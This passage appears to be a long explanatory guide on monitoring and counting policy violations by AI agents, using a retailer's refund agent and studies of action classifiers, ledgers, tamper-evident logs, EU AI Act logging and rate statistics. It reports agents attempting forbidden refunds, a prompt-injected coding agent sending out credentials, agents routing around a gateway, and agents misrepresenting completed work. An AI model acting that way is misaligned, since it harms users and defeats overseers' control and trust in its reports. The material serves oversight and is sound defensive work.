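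None of the three benchmarks recorded timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test time limits. One rule allowed an agent to export data only if the user had consented within the previous 24 hours. MonPoly passed an export 12 hours after consent, flagged one after 48 hours, and passed another once the user had consented again. A second rule flagged the third adjustment of a device within six hours, and the retailer could use a rule of the same form to limit how often a card receives refunds. The researchers also generated 1,400 sessions to test time limits, and MonPoly gave the right verdict on all of them. Because the sessions were generated from the same rules that MonPoly checked, the perfect score shows that the program applies the rules correctly but does not measure how much real misconduct the rules would catch.

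### Rules about what text means

Checking the rule against misleading customers requires the agent's message, the trace to compare it with, and the operator's instructions, in case the operator told the agent to mislead. A coded check could search for "I've passed this to Finance" and look for the handover in the trace, but it would miss the same claim in other words and messages that mislead by leaving something out.

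Coded rules achieved little on R-Judge. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm was in the text, such as a leaked private detail or dangerous advice, and could not be detected from the sequence of tool calls.

A model or a person has to read such messages, and a model may give different answers for the same message. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes how Cursor ran test cases repeatedly through the classifier that reviews its coding agent's actions. When the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the policy or the prompt was usually too vague.

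Models also misjudge whether a user has authorized an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real coding-agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorize the agent to overwrite a branch's history.

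Anthropic hides the agent's messages and the tool results from this classifier, so that neither the agent's excuses nor text planted in the tool results can influence it. The retailer can't do the same for its fourth rule, because the reviewer has to judge the agent's messages. A reviewer also can't establish from a transcript whether the agent intended to mislead. A workable policy would forbid the agent from telling customers anything that the trace contradicts, regardless of intent.

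### Before the action, during the session or afterwards

Only a check that runs before the action can stop a refund from going out. It can use only the proposed call and earlier events, the customer has to wait while it runs, and a false alarm blocks legitimate work.

A monitor that runs alongside the session can add up evidence over several calls. Anthropic's coding agent, for instance, hands control back to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in one session. Among the recorded AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, one of the general rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4%, only at that call in 17.7%, and not at all in 29.9%. When a rule fired early, the median lead was one tool call, so a monitor that reads the log every five minutes would usually be too late. Some of these early flags may have been coincidental, because rules that flag every payment can fire on the user's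 legitimate payments before the attack begins.

A check run after the session can't prevent a violation, but it can use the most evidence, including the final reply, the payment company's ledger and any complaint from the customer. It can also apply policies written after the session, though having a model reread every stored session for each new policy is expensive.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to avoid most of that rereading. A writer model reads each session once, without seeing any policy, and produces a ledger, which is a short factual account of what the agent did, to whom, for what amount and with what result. Later, a reader model receives the ledger and one policy, gives a verdict, and rates how suspicious the session is from 1 to 10. The October 2026 study used 900 recorded sessions, 300 each from τ-bench, its successor τ²-bench,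 and SHADE-Arena. Half of the agents sampled from SHADE-Arena had also completed a hidden harmful task. Scripts worked out the correct verdicts from the tool results.

The researchers measured accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen violating session scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The same 12-billion-parameter model wrote and read the ledger.

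| Policies | 12B model, ledger | 12B model, full session | 31B model, full session |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, one action | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 |
| SHADE-Arena, several facts combined | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| τ-bench, one action | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 |
| τ-bench, several facts combined | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 |

The ledger did significantly better than rereading with the same model on four of the study's eight sets of policies, with no significant difference on the other four. Most of the gain on SHADE-Arena's combined policies came from one policy, which forbade emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. An AUC doesn't translate directly into a violation count, because someone still has to choose the score at which a session counts as a violation. With thresholds set to allow at most 10% false flags, the ledger reader caught 60% of the violations of the combined policies,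 against 45% for the larger model and 6% for the smaller one reading full sessions.

Checking one SHADE-Arena session against one policy took 34,000 tokens with a ledger and 30,100 without. Checking it against eight policies separately took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without. When policies arrive one at a time, the ledger therefore saves tokens from the second policy onward. With ten policies in one request, on a set of calendar tasks, rereading the session was about as accurate as using the ledger and took about as many tokens.

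The ledgers did worst on policies about the content of messages, like the retailer's fourth rule. On two such policies, rereading the sessions with the same model scored 0.127 higher. Ledgers also tended to omit who had acted. In τ²-bench, customers can change their own phone settings, and in 14 compliant sessions the ledger recorded a customer's roaming change but not who made it. The reader flagged 12 of these sessions as violations by the agent. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the writer. They advise keeping the original sessions, because later checks that use only the ledger can't recover facts it omits.

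A short program can check the retailer's first three rules from well-kept traces, so those rules don't need a ledger. The retailer might use a ledger for new policies that combine several facts and are hard to write as code, and might have a model reread the full session when a violation depends on what a message meant.

### What a violation total mixes together

Suppose the retailer's dashboard shows 752 violations for one day. After review, they turn out to be four different things:

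| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attempted and blocked | 640 |
| Blocked although permitted | 60 |
| Attempted and approved by a person | 40 |
| Completed and detected later | 12 |

The 640 blocked attempts show that agents often try forbidden actions and that the check stops them. The twelve completed refunds are the cases where money went out against a rule without approval. If the retailer tightened its check and blocked those twelve, the total would still be 752, although the result would be much better.

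The 60 permitted calls are the check's mistakes, like AWS's $500 refund, and a log of denials can't separate them from the 640. The violation count also depends on which denials the team includes. Anthropic's classifier has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flagged. On real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, but only 0.4% remained blocked after the second. A team that counted first-stage flags would report about twenty times as many false violations from the same traffic as one that counted final blocks.

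Whether the 40 approved calls were violations depends on the policy. The approval rule permits a $260 refund once a person approves it, so a refund that waited for approval was not a violation. The same-customer rule makes no exception for approved refunds. If a supervisor approves a refund to a stranger's card, the agent still commits a violation by issuing it, and the retailer should count it as one.

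A team should count apparent violations that a person approved separately, because approval is weak evidence that anyone considered the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. It also describes a test in which a research vendor replaced one harmless prompt with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and a supervisor responsible for a refund budget may read more carefully. Even so, a team that treats every approved action as permitted will miss some violations.

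### Actions blocked and chats interrupted

Cursor's figures for its automatic reviewer show why a team should report both blocks and interruptions, which are easy to confuse. Gomes and McPeak write that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats with the reviewer on interrupt the user at least once. Cursor reported these figures itself and gives neither the underlying counts nor the period they cover.

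Both percentages are small, but they have different denominators. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls on the user's list of allowed commands run immediately, and calls that can run in a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access) run there. Only the remaining calls reach the classifier, and the 4% is a share of those. When the classifier blocks a call, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent often finds another approach without interrupting the user.

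In a hypothetical set of 100 chats with 50 calls each, an average of five calls per chat reach the classifier, which blocks 20 of the 500 it reviews. That is 4% of the reviewed calls but 0.4% of all 5,000. If the agents work around 13 of the blocks and the other seven each interrupt a different user's chat, 7% of chats have an interruption. If all seven occurred in one chat, the same 20 blocks would interrupt 1% of chats.

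Gomes and McPeak add that some enterprise customers previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked. That figure describes only some customers under an earlier arrangement, while the 4% covers only the actions that the classifier reviews, across all of Cursor's users, so the difference does not show a tenfold improvement.

OpenAI has published a fuller breakdown for a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer therefore denied about 1% of the actions it reviewed and 0.07% of all actions.

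### Rules for counting the hard cases

The first difficulty is that a policy can be ambiguous. The retailer's approval rule doesn't specify whether the $200 limit applies to each refund or to each order. Suppose thirty orders each receive two $130 refunds without approval. There are thirty violations if the limit applies to each order and none if it applies to each refund. Nagarajan and colleagues had the same trouble with a policy against changing a reservation that the user had not named. Their labels required the exact six-character code, although customers usually describe the trip instead, and the researchers eventually excluded the policy.

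The retailer should put the thirty orders in a separate "undecided" count rather than let each reviewer choose how to read the policy. It should publish that count beside the confirmed violations and ask the policy's owner to clarify the wording in a new version. The old cases stay undecided, because the wording in force at the time did not settle them.

A new version of a policy can change the violation count even if the agents behave as before. In the retailer's histogram of 1,000 approved refunds, shortening the limit on an approval's age from ten minutes to five would raise the day's violations from 12 to 70. The retailer should judge each refund by the version in force when the call started, and mark the change on any chart. To compare the periods before and after the change, it can apply both versions to the same days.

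AWS's policy engine has a mode called LOG_ONLY, which evaluates and records decisions without enforcing them. Denials in this mode need their own label because the calls still go ahead, and counting them as blocked attempts would hide completed actions. Old sessions that break a new rule also need a separate count, because the agents broke no policy that existed at the time.

Detectors change too. Unlike a new policy version, a repaired detector shows that the old count was wrong even for the rule in force at the time. Nagarajan and colleagues found that their script had matched some tool calls with the wrong results. After the repair, violations of a $100 spending limit rose from 64 to 79 in the same 300 sessions, under the same policy text. The retailer should rerun the repaired detector on the stored sessions and publish the correction.

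One action can break several policies. A $260 refund to a stranger's card on a lapsed approval breaks both the same-customer rule and the ten-minute rule. In the AgentDojo recordings, the five general rules produced 1,677 matches on 1,354 successful attacks, because 323 of the attacks matched two rules each. Adding the per-rule counts would overstate the number of flagged attacks by 24%. The retailer should count the refund once under each policy it breaks and once in the total. This works only if the detector tests every policy. In Cedar, one matching "forbid" is enough to deny a call, so a log that keeps only the denial can't show how many rules the call broke.

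Two detectors can also flag the same refund under the same rule, for example a check at the gateway and the program that runs at night. The team can match the two flags by the tool call's identifier and count them as one violation. If an agent tries a blocked refund three times in one session, both the number of attempts and the number of sessions are worth reporting. The team also has to decide what counts as one action. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of shell commands as a single action, so deleting ten files would count as one action if the agent did it in one chain, but ten if it used separate calls.

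## What a violation record contains and how it is kept

A team can separate blocked attempts from completed violations, or one policy version from the next, only if it stored those details at the time. Suppose a customer asks the retailer to refund a $350 stand mixer, and the agent requests the refund without first asking a supervisor. The check at the gateway blocks the call, and the retailer stores this record:

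| Field | Value | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | `evt-20418` | Is this a new attempt or a second copy of the same record? |
| Time of the attempt | 6 October, 15:32:07 | Which policy version applied, and what happened first? |
| Session | `s-88213` | What did the customer ask for, and what did the agent do after the block? |
| Agent and model version | Refund agent 4.2, August model | Did these attempts begin with an update? |
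| Account acted for | Customer 3071 | Was this person entitled to the refund? |
| Tool and call identifier | `issue_refund`, `call_9c20` | Do other flags concern the same call? |
| Arguments | $350, order 5519, card (hashed), no approval | Was the amount really above the limit? |
| Policy and version | Refund approval, version 3 | Which wording did the agent break? |
| Detector and version | Gateway check 1.8 | Which flags need rechecking if the detector had a bug? |
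| Decision | Deny | Did the check try to stop the call or only log it? |
| Took effect | No | Did money leave the company? |
| Severity | Medium | Which cases should a reviewer open first? |
| Reviewer and disposition | None yet | Was the flag right, and who decided? |

The retailer should record "no approval" explicitly. If the field were missing, a later reader couldn't tell whether the agent had supplied no approval or the software had failed to log one.

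The decision doesn't show whether the action took effect. A call that AWS's policy engine denies in LOG_ONLY mode still runs, and a refund that the gateway allows can fail at the payment company. If the connection drops just after the gateway forwards a refund, the field that records the outcome needs a third value, "unknown", until someone checks the payment company's ledger.

Each record needs both the time of the attempt and the time the record arrived. If the retailer kept only the arrival time and a network fault delayed the record of a 23:58 attempt by five minutes, the attempt would count towards the next day, and possibly under the next policy version. Storing both times also shows how long records take to arrive.

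The account in a violation record should come from the sign-in system, because anyone can type another customer's name into a conversation. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that ignores the user identity supplied by the agent software and accepts only users whose messages carry a valid signature. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a number that works only once, so an attacker can't reuse an old message.

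Version numbers are unreliable because someone can edit a prompt and forget to change the number. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) recommend also storing hashes of the prompts, policies and tool lists. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data does. They also recommend that the system write a signed record each time it starts, with the policy's hash, the list of tools and the model's settings. A violation record can then point to that startup record instead of repeating the whole configuration.

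### From the gateway to the dashboard

An agent that can run commands may be able to edit a log file on its own machine, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for logs on a separate machine that neither the agent nor its tools can modify. The retailer's gateway can write the record with credentials that the agent doesn't hold.

This protects only what passes through the gateway. When Kodathala tested two agent products that kept their built-in shell, file and web tools alongside the gateway, the model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools without calling the gateway. The gateway's log would have contained nothing about the action, even though nobody could have tampered with it. The retailer also has to close every other route to the payment company.

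The next step is to remove duplicates. The gateway sends each record to the log and waits for an acknowledgement. If none arrives, it sends the record again, because either the record or the acknowledgement could have been lost. Suppose the gateway blocks 700 calls in a day and a network fault causes 40 of the records to arrive twice. Software that counts every arrival would report 740 blocked calls.

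The event identifier prevents duplicate records if the gateway creates it before the first attempt to send and reuses it on every retry. The database then rejects any second row with the same identifier. This makes the operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. The platform for observing and controlling agents described in *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) receives events this way. If the database assigned the identifier on arrival instead, every retry would look like a new event.

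If an agent actually attempts the refund three times, each call needs its own identifier. The retailer should also investigate any record that arrives with a known identifier but different contents, because the mismatch is either a software fault or an attempt to replace evidence. Discarding the second version would hide the problem in either case.

The record then enters an append-only log, where software can add entries but can't edit or delete existing ones. The log is slow to search, so the retailer copies each entry into a table. Toruk's platform uses one wide table of events, with ordinary columns for details such as the session and a flexible field for details that vary by event type. The retailer could put the policy, decision and severity in columns, since its reviewers will filter by them constantly, and leave the arguments in the flexible field.

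The dashboard's totals come from the table. Because the table is a copy of the log, the team can delete it, rebuild it from the log and get the same totals.

The team needs the stored records to correct its counts after repairing a detector. If version 1.8 of the gateway check had wrongly added delivery charges to refunds, the team could retest the stored amounts in every flag from that version, which it couldn't do with only a daily total of 640 blocked attempts. Recounting from the records also exposes faults in the live counters. If a counter is lower than the recount, it probably lost events in a restart, and if it is higher, it may have included retries.

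### Why a review never overwrites the flag

A reviewer opens the stand mixer case the next morning and decides that it was a false alarm. The obvious way to store this is to change the record's status. The retailer should instead append a new record that refers to `evt-20418`, and do the same if anyone revises the decision:

| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October, 15:32 | Flag | $350 refund requested without approval, denied |
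| 7 October, 09:10 | Disposition by reviewer A | False alarm: a supervisor had granted approval A-5602 |
| 8 October, 11:45 | Disposition by reviewer B | Confirmed: A-5602 belongs to a different order |

The table behind the dashboard can show only the latest disposition, while the log keeps all three records. If reviewer A's decision had replaced the flag, reviewer B might never have seen the case. The team also couldn't calculate how often the detector raises false alarms, because marking a flag as a false alarm would erase it before it could be counted. And anyone with permission to review could remove an embarrassing violation from the record.

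Appending also explains why published figures change. A report written on the evening of 7 October counts the case as a false alarm, while one written the next evening counts it as a confirmed attempt. Both are correct as of the date they were written, and the team can reproduce either from the log. Every published total should therefore include the cutoff date for the reviews it covers.

The same method works for other fields that people revise. If the ledger later shows that money did move, or a manager raises the severity from medium to high, each change gets its own record with a time and a name.

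### The hash chain

An append-only setting stops most people from changing the log, but an administrator may be able to switch it off. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each entry stores a hash that depends on its own contents and on the previous entry's hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, *i* is the entry's position in the log, and h(0) is a fixed starting value.

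A toy function is enough to follow the arithmetic by hand. Let each record be just a refund amount, let h(0) be 0, and let H be the last three digits of 7 × the previous hash + 3 × the amount. Three violation records then give:

| Record | Amount | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $260 | 7 × 0 + 3 × 260 = 780 | 780 |
| 2 | $350 | 7 × 780 + 3 × 350 = 6,510 | 510 |
| 3 | $275 | 7 × 510 + 3 × 275 = 4,395 | 395 |

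Suppose someone later changes the second amount to $150, which would need no approval. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 910 for that record, finds 510 in the log and knows that something has changed. The auditor would also detect it if someone deleted the second record, because the third would then follow the first directly and should have the hash 285, but the log contains 395.

In the toy version, anyone can find two amounts that give the same result. Real systems therefore use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small working log of this type. Each entry has an identifier, a time, the previous hash and its own hash, and the first entry uses "GENESIS" as its previous hash. A checking program recalculates the chain and reports how many entries it checked and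 where it found the first mismatch.

Programs must turn the same record into the same bytes before hashing it. If one program writes the amount before the card and another writes the card first, their hashes differ even though the facts are the same. Kodathala's gateway avoids this problem by sorting the fields and removing spaces before it signs a message, and a log can do the same before hashing a record.

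Someone who controls the whole log can defeat the chain by recalculating it. After changing the amount in the second record to $150, they would store 910 as that record's hash and 195 as the third record's hash, and every check would pass. They could also cut records from the end, since the remaining chain is still consistent. To catch either change, the retailer has to give the latest hash to somebody outside its control. If that person holds 395 as the third record's hash, the 195 in the altered log won't match.

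*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to deposit such a hash, including trusted timestamp services, public transparency logs and blockchains. Only the hash has to leave the company, so the customer's details stay private. The paper points out that an append-only log on the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. If the retailer deposits a hash only once an hour, someone could rewrite up to an hour of records before the next deposit.

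With regular deposits, the chain lets an auditor detect any change made to a record after the deposit that covers it. It doesn't show that the log is complete. If the software had never logged the $350 attempt, the log would contain $260 with the hash 780 and $275 with the hash 285, and an auditor would find nothing wrong. A record that was false from the start would also pass.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while comparison with a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The paper also proves more generally that if the party under audit leaves out a violation, the remaining entries, their signatures and any outside copies of their hashes all still verify. They therefore can't support a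 claim that no violation occurred. One authentic record of a forbidden refund, together with a complete list of approvals, is enough to refute such a claim. Finding events missing from the log requires a second source, such as the payment company's ledger.

### Three published designs

Three papers from 2026 describe what an agent's record should contain, each for a different purpose. Toruk built a platform that monitors agents as they work. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers on the security of agents that can take on outside tools and combines their ideas into a reference design. Dehghantanha and Homayoun survey attacks on agents and recommend logs that investigators can use after an attack.

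| | Toruk | Chen and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main unit | Typed events in a session's tree | Tool runs tied to steps of the agent's plan | Tool calls, policy decisions and approvals |
| Tool arguments | The arguments themselves | Inputs, in no fixed format | Hashes |
| Evidence for a decision | A "denied" event | The decision and a hash of its context | The decision, with the policy's version and hash |
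| Protection of the record | Access keys for each project | Signatures and a chain of origin | A hash-chained log on a separate machine |

Toruk's design is the easiest to search. It has separate event types for model calls, tool calls, tool results, web addresses and the agent's plan, so software can compare the tools an agent intended to use with those it used. Its weak point is the evidence that a block worked. The platform writes a "denied" event when an incoming report matches a blocking rule, and Toruk calls these events a durable audit of prevented actions. But it also notes that enforcement depends on the agent's cooperation, and that an operator can't control an agent that fails to reach the platform. A "denied" event therefore shows only that a reported action matched a rule, and the retailer would still need its "took effect" field to know whether the refund went out.

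Chen and colleagues focus on the links between events. In their example, a developer asks a coding agent to summarise bug reports, one of which contains hidden instructions from an attacker. The agent reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them to an outside address. The log shows both actions, and each looks ordinary, but nothing in it connects the credentials file to the outgoing message, and the theft goes unnoticed for days. They propose tying the inputs, outputs and effects of each tool run to a step in the plan. In the stand mixer case, this could show that the agent skipped the supervisor because the customer had pasted in a sentence claiming that approval already existed.

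This design is the least tested of the three. Chen and colleagues write that no deployed system yet implements all of it, and that some of the standards it needs don't exist. None of the ten agent security benchmarks they examined checks whether an audit record has the necessary fields, so a vendor's good score on such a benchmark is no evidence that its logs would support an investigation.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the most attention to protecting the log. They use hashes for arguments, but a reviewer can't tell from a hash that the refund was for $350, and can only use it to check that a copy from elsewhere matches the original. Their list for investigators includes prompts and conversation history, which could supply the missing details but would also bring back the personal data that hashes keep out.

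None of the three papers specifies a field for a reviewer's decision. The retailer could combine Toruk's event types, the links from Chen and colleagues, and the protected storage from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, but it would have to add the review records itself.

### Evidence against privacy

A complete record of the stand mixer session includes the customer's name, card details and messages, and perhaps an explanation of why they need the money back. Keeping more of this helps the retailer investigate complaints, but it also gives a thief or a curious employee more to read.

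Of the retailer's four rules, only the one against misleading customers requires the text of the messages to check. Software can check even the same-customer rule without readable card numbers, by comparing hashes to see whether two numbers match.

Similarly, only some attacks require raw text to detect. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches each type of attack with the data that could reveal it. Finding an instruction such as "ignore previous rules" requires the raw text of the prompt or document. Document identifiers are enough to show that the same document keeps appearing in sessions with violations, and a hash of a passage is enough to show that somebody changed it. To catch a tool result with unexpected fields or an unusually long entry, the team needs only the field names, data types and lengths.

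Hashing protects less than it appears to when the original has few possible values. Anyone who obtains the plain hash of a refund amount can find the match by hashing every amount from $0.01 to $10,000, which takes a million attempts. Card numbers are similarly exposed if a thief also knows the first six and last four of the sixteen digits, because the six unknown digits allow a million possibilities and the check digit cuts those to 100,000.

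A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this guessing as long as the key stays secret. The retailer should keep the key on a different system from the log. Using one key for all records lets the team see that a card appears in thirty cases, but it also lets anyone with access to the log follow that card across sessions. Using a separate key for each session prevents this and still allows the same-customer check, but the team can't find repeated abuse of one card.

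Access can be divided the same way. People who watch the dashboard need only totals, while reviewers need the messages in the cases they are reviewing. The retailer can store messages separately in encrypted form, require a case number to open them, and log each time someone does. Passwords and access tokens should never enter the record, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend masking them.

The two kinds of data can also have different retention periods. The retailer might delete messages after 90 days and keep violation records for two years, with an exception for open cases. Before the messages are deleted, the reviewer should write down the facts behind the disposition, or nobody will be able to check it later. Before the violation records expire, the team should save the final counts and the policy and detector versions that produced them, because it won't be able to recompute the totals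 afterward.

Removing a record breaks a hash chain, so when a person asks for erasure, Kodathala's log clears the encrypted personal contents but leaves the row in place. The chain's hashes must still be checkable after the retailer clears those contents. To allow this, each row can hold a hash of the encrypted contents, and the chain can cover that hash. An auditor can then still confirm that a refund was denied at 15:32 under version 3 of the policy, but can't recover what the customer wrote.

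### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products covered by its Annex I, such as machinery. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that decides which customers may buy on credit could be.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

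The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A company with any other high-risk system must decide which fields serve the three purposes.

The EU AI Act's *Article 19* sets log-keeping rules for the provider, which develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that builds a high-risk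 agent and uses it in its own business can be both provider and deployer. Under Article 19, providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include all three articles. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

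How much a log must record about the people who work with an agent is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. The wording of Article 12 partly supports this reading, since a log without human decisions may do little to help a deployer monitor how the system operates. But Article 12 explicitly requires the names of human checkers only for biometric identification. The retailer's record already includes the approval, the reviewer and the disposition, so it would meet much of the stricter reading.

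## Turning violation counts into rates that can be compared

Suppose the retailer's agents tried 60 times in one day to refund someone other than the customer whose order they had looked up, and the gateway check denied every attempt. To judge whether 60 is a lot, the oversight team has to divide it by the exposure, the amount of activity in which a violation could have occurred. The team can measure exposure in several ways, and these can lead to opposite conclusions.

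### Choosing the denominator

On that day, half of the 20,000 sessions went to version 4.2 of the refund agent and half to version 4.3. Version 4.3 looks up more details before it acts and handles many refunds that version 4.2 would have passed to staff.

| Denominator | Version 4.2 (24 attempts) | Version 4.3 (36 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000, or 24 attempts per 10,000 | 10,000, or 36 per 10,000 |
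| Hours of agent work | 400, or 6.0 per 100 | 500, or 7.2 per 100 |
| Tool calls | 80,000, or 3.0 per 10,000 | 160,000, or 2.25 per 10,000 |
| Refund requests | 4,000, or 6.0 per 1,000 | 8,000, or 4.5 per 1,000 |

Version 4.3 is 50% worse by sessions and 20% worse by hours, but 25% better by tool calls and by refund requests.

The tool-call rate is the least useful of these. Version 4.3's extra lookups help double the denominator, which lowers the rate for a given number of violations, even though a lookup can't send money to the wrong person. Anthropic's sample of API tool calls had a related problem, since agents that made many calls counted for more. Violations per hour is a suitable measure for agents that work unattended for long periods, but if a model does the same work in half the time with the same number of violations, its hourly rate doubles.

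The rate per refund request comes closest to measuring how well each version follows the rule, because every refund request is an opportunity to break it. The rate per session still matters to customers, who have more refunds denied under version 4.3 because it attempts more of them.

Each rule needs its own definition of an opportunity to violate it. For the approval rule, an opportunity is a refund request above $200. For the ten-minute rule, it is a refund that uses an approval, and for the rule against misleading customers, it is any message to a customer. Agents can change these denominators. If an agent splits a refund to stay under the limit, the refund drops out of the count of requests above $200. An agent that retries after a denial adds to both the violations and the opportunities.

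### From a call to a session

If every call has the same chance *p* of breaking a rule, and no call affects another, then the chance of at least one violation in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* calls comply. The day's 60 attempts in 240,000 calls give a *p* of 0.00025. A session of twelve calls then has a 0.3% chance of containing an attempt, and a session of 200 calls has a 4.9% chance. The chance reaches 50% at about 2,770 calls.

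The same formula shows why a large fleet will eventually produce rare events. If one call in a million does something terrible, the retailer has a 21% chance of seeing it on a given day and a 99.9% chance over a month. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that people query billions of times a day.

The formula also helps when two published rates have different denominators. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misrepresented what work it had completed in 259 of every 100,000 turns of ChatGPT traffic, or 0.26%. The first rate is about eight times the second,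 but it is per session rather than per turn. If turns were independent, an eight-turn conversation would have a 2.1% chance of containing at least one case at the 0.26% rate. The two studies also differ in product, users and definition of the behaviour, so the calculation doesn't show that the underlying rates are equal, only that the gap between the published figures is no evidence of a difference.

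Violations by agents are rarely independent. With a *p* of 0.00025, the formula predicts attempts in about 60 of the 20,000 sessions. The retailer finds them in only 45, because an agent that has just received a denial is much more likely than others to make an attempt. When violations cluster like this, the formula overstates how many sessions contain one and doesn't show how many a bad session can contain.

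### One stuck session

The next day is identical, except that one agent gets stuck and requests the same forbidden refund 400 times.

| | Ordinary day | Day with the stuck session |
|---|---|---|
| Denied refunds | 60 | 460 |
| Sessions with a denied refund | 45 | 46 |
| Denied refunds per 10,000 calls | 2.5 | 19.1 |
| Violating sessions per 10,000 | 22.5 | 23.0 |

The team should report the total number of denied refunds, the session count, and the most denied refunds in any one session. A manager who sees only the total will think that behaviour across the fleet has become almost eight times worse, while the session count alone will hide a fault that made 400 attempts to send money to the wrong person.

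Clustering also makes totals less certain. If events are independent, their count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or 7.7 for 60 attempts. But suppose 35 of the 45 sessions had one attempt, five had two and five had three. If the sessions are independent, the team can estimate the standard deviation of the total by squaring each session's count, adding the squares and taking the square root. Here the squares add up to 35 + 20 + 45 = 100, so the standard deviation is 10. On the day with the stuck session it is about 400, nearly all of it due to that session.

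Sessions can also cluster. One persistent customer might open twenty, or one faulty product page might confuse every agent that reads it. If most of a day's violating sessions share a cause, those sessions are evidence of only one problem.

### Correcting for detector errors

The counts so far have come from a gateway check that compares two card numbers and seldom makes a mistake. A model that reads messages for misleading claims makes more mistakes. Two figures describe its accuracy: sensitivity, the share of violating sessions it flags, and specificity, the share of compliant sessions it does not flag.

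Suppose 10 of the day's 20,000 sessions contain a misleading message, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating sessions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Compliant sessions | 20 | 19,970 | 19,990 |
| Total | 29 | 19,971 | 20,000 |

Only 9 of the 29 flags are correct. The detector wrongly flags one compliant session in a thousand, but there are about 2,000 compliant sessions for every violating one. A dashboard that counts every flag as a violation shows 14.5 violations per 10,000 sessions, when the true rate is 5.

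Walter Rogan, a physician, and Beth Gladen, a biostatistician, published a correction for this problem in medical screening. The flagged rate has two parts, since the detector flags some violating sessions correctly and some compliant sessions by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

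Here that is (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00045 / 0.899 = 0.0005, or 10 sessions in 20,000.

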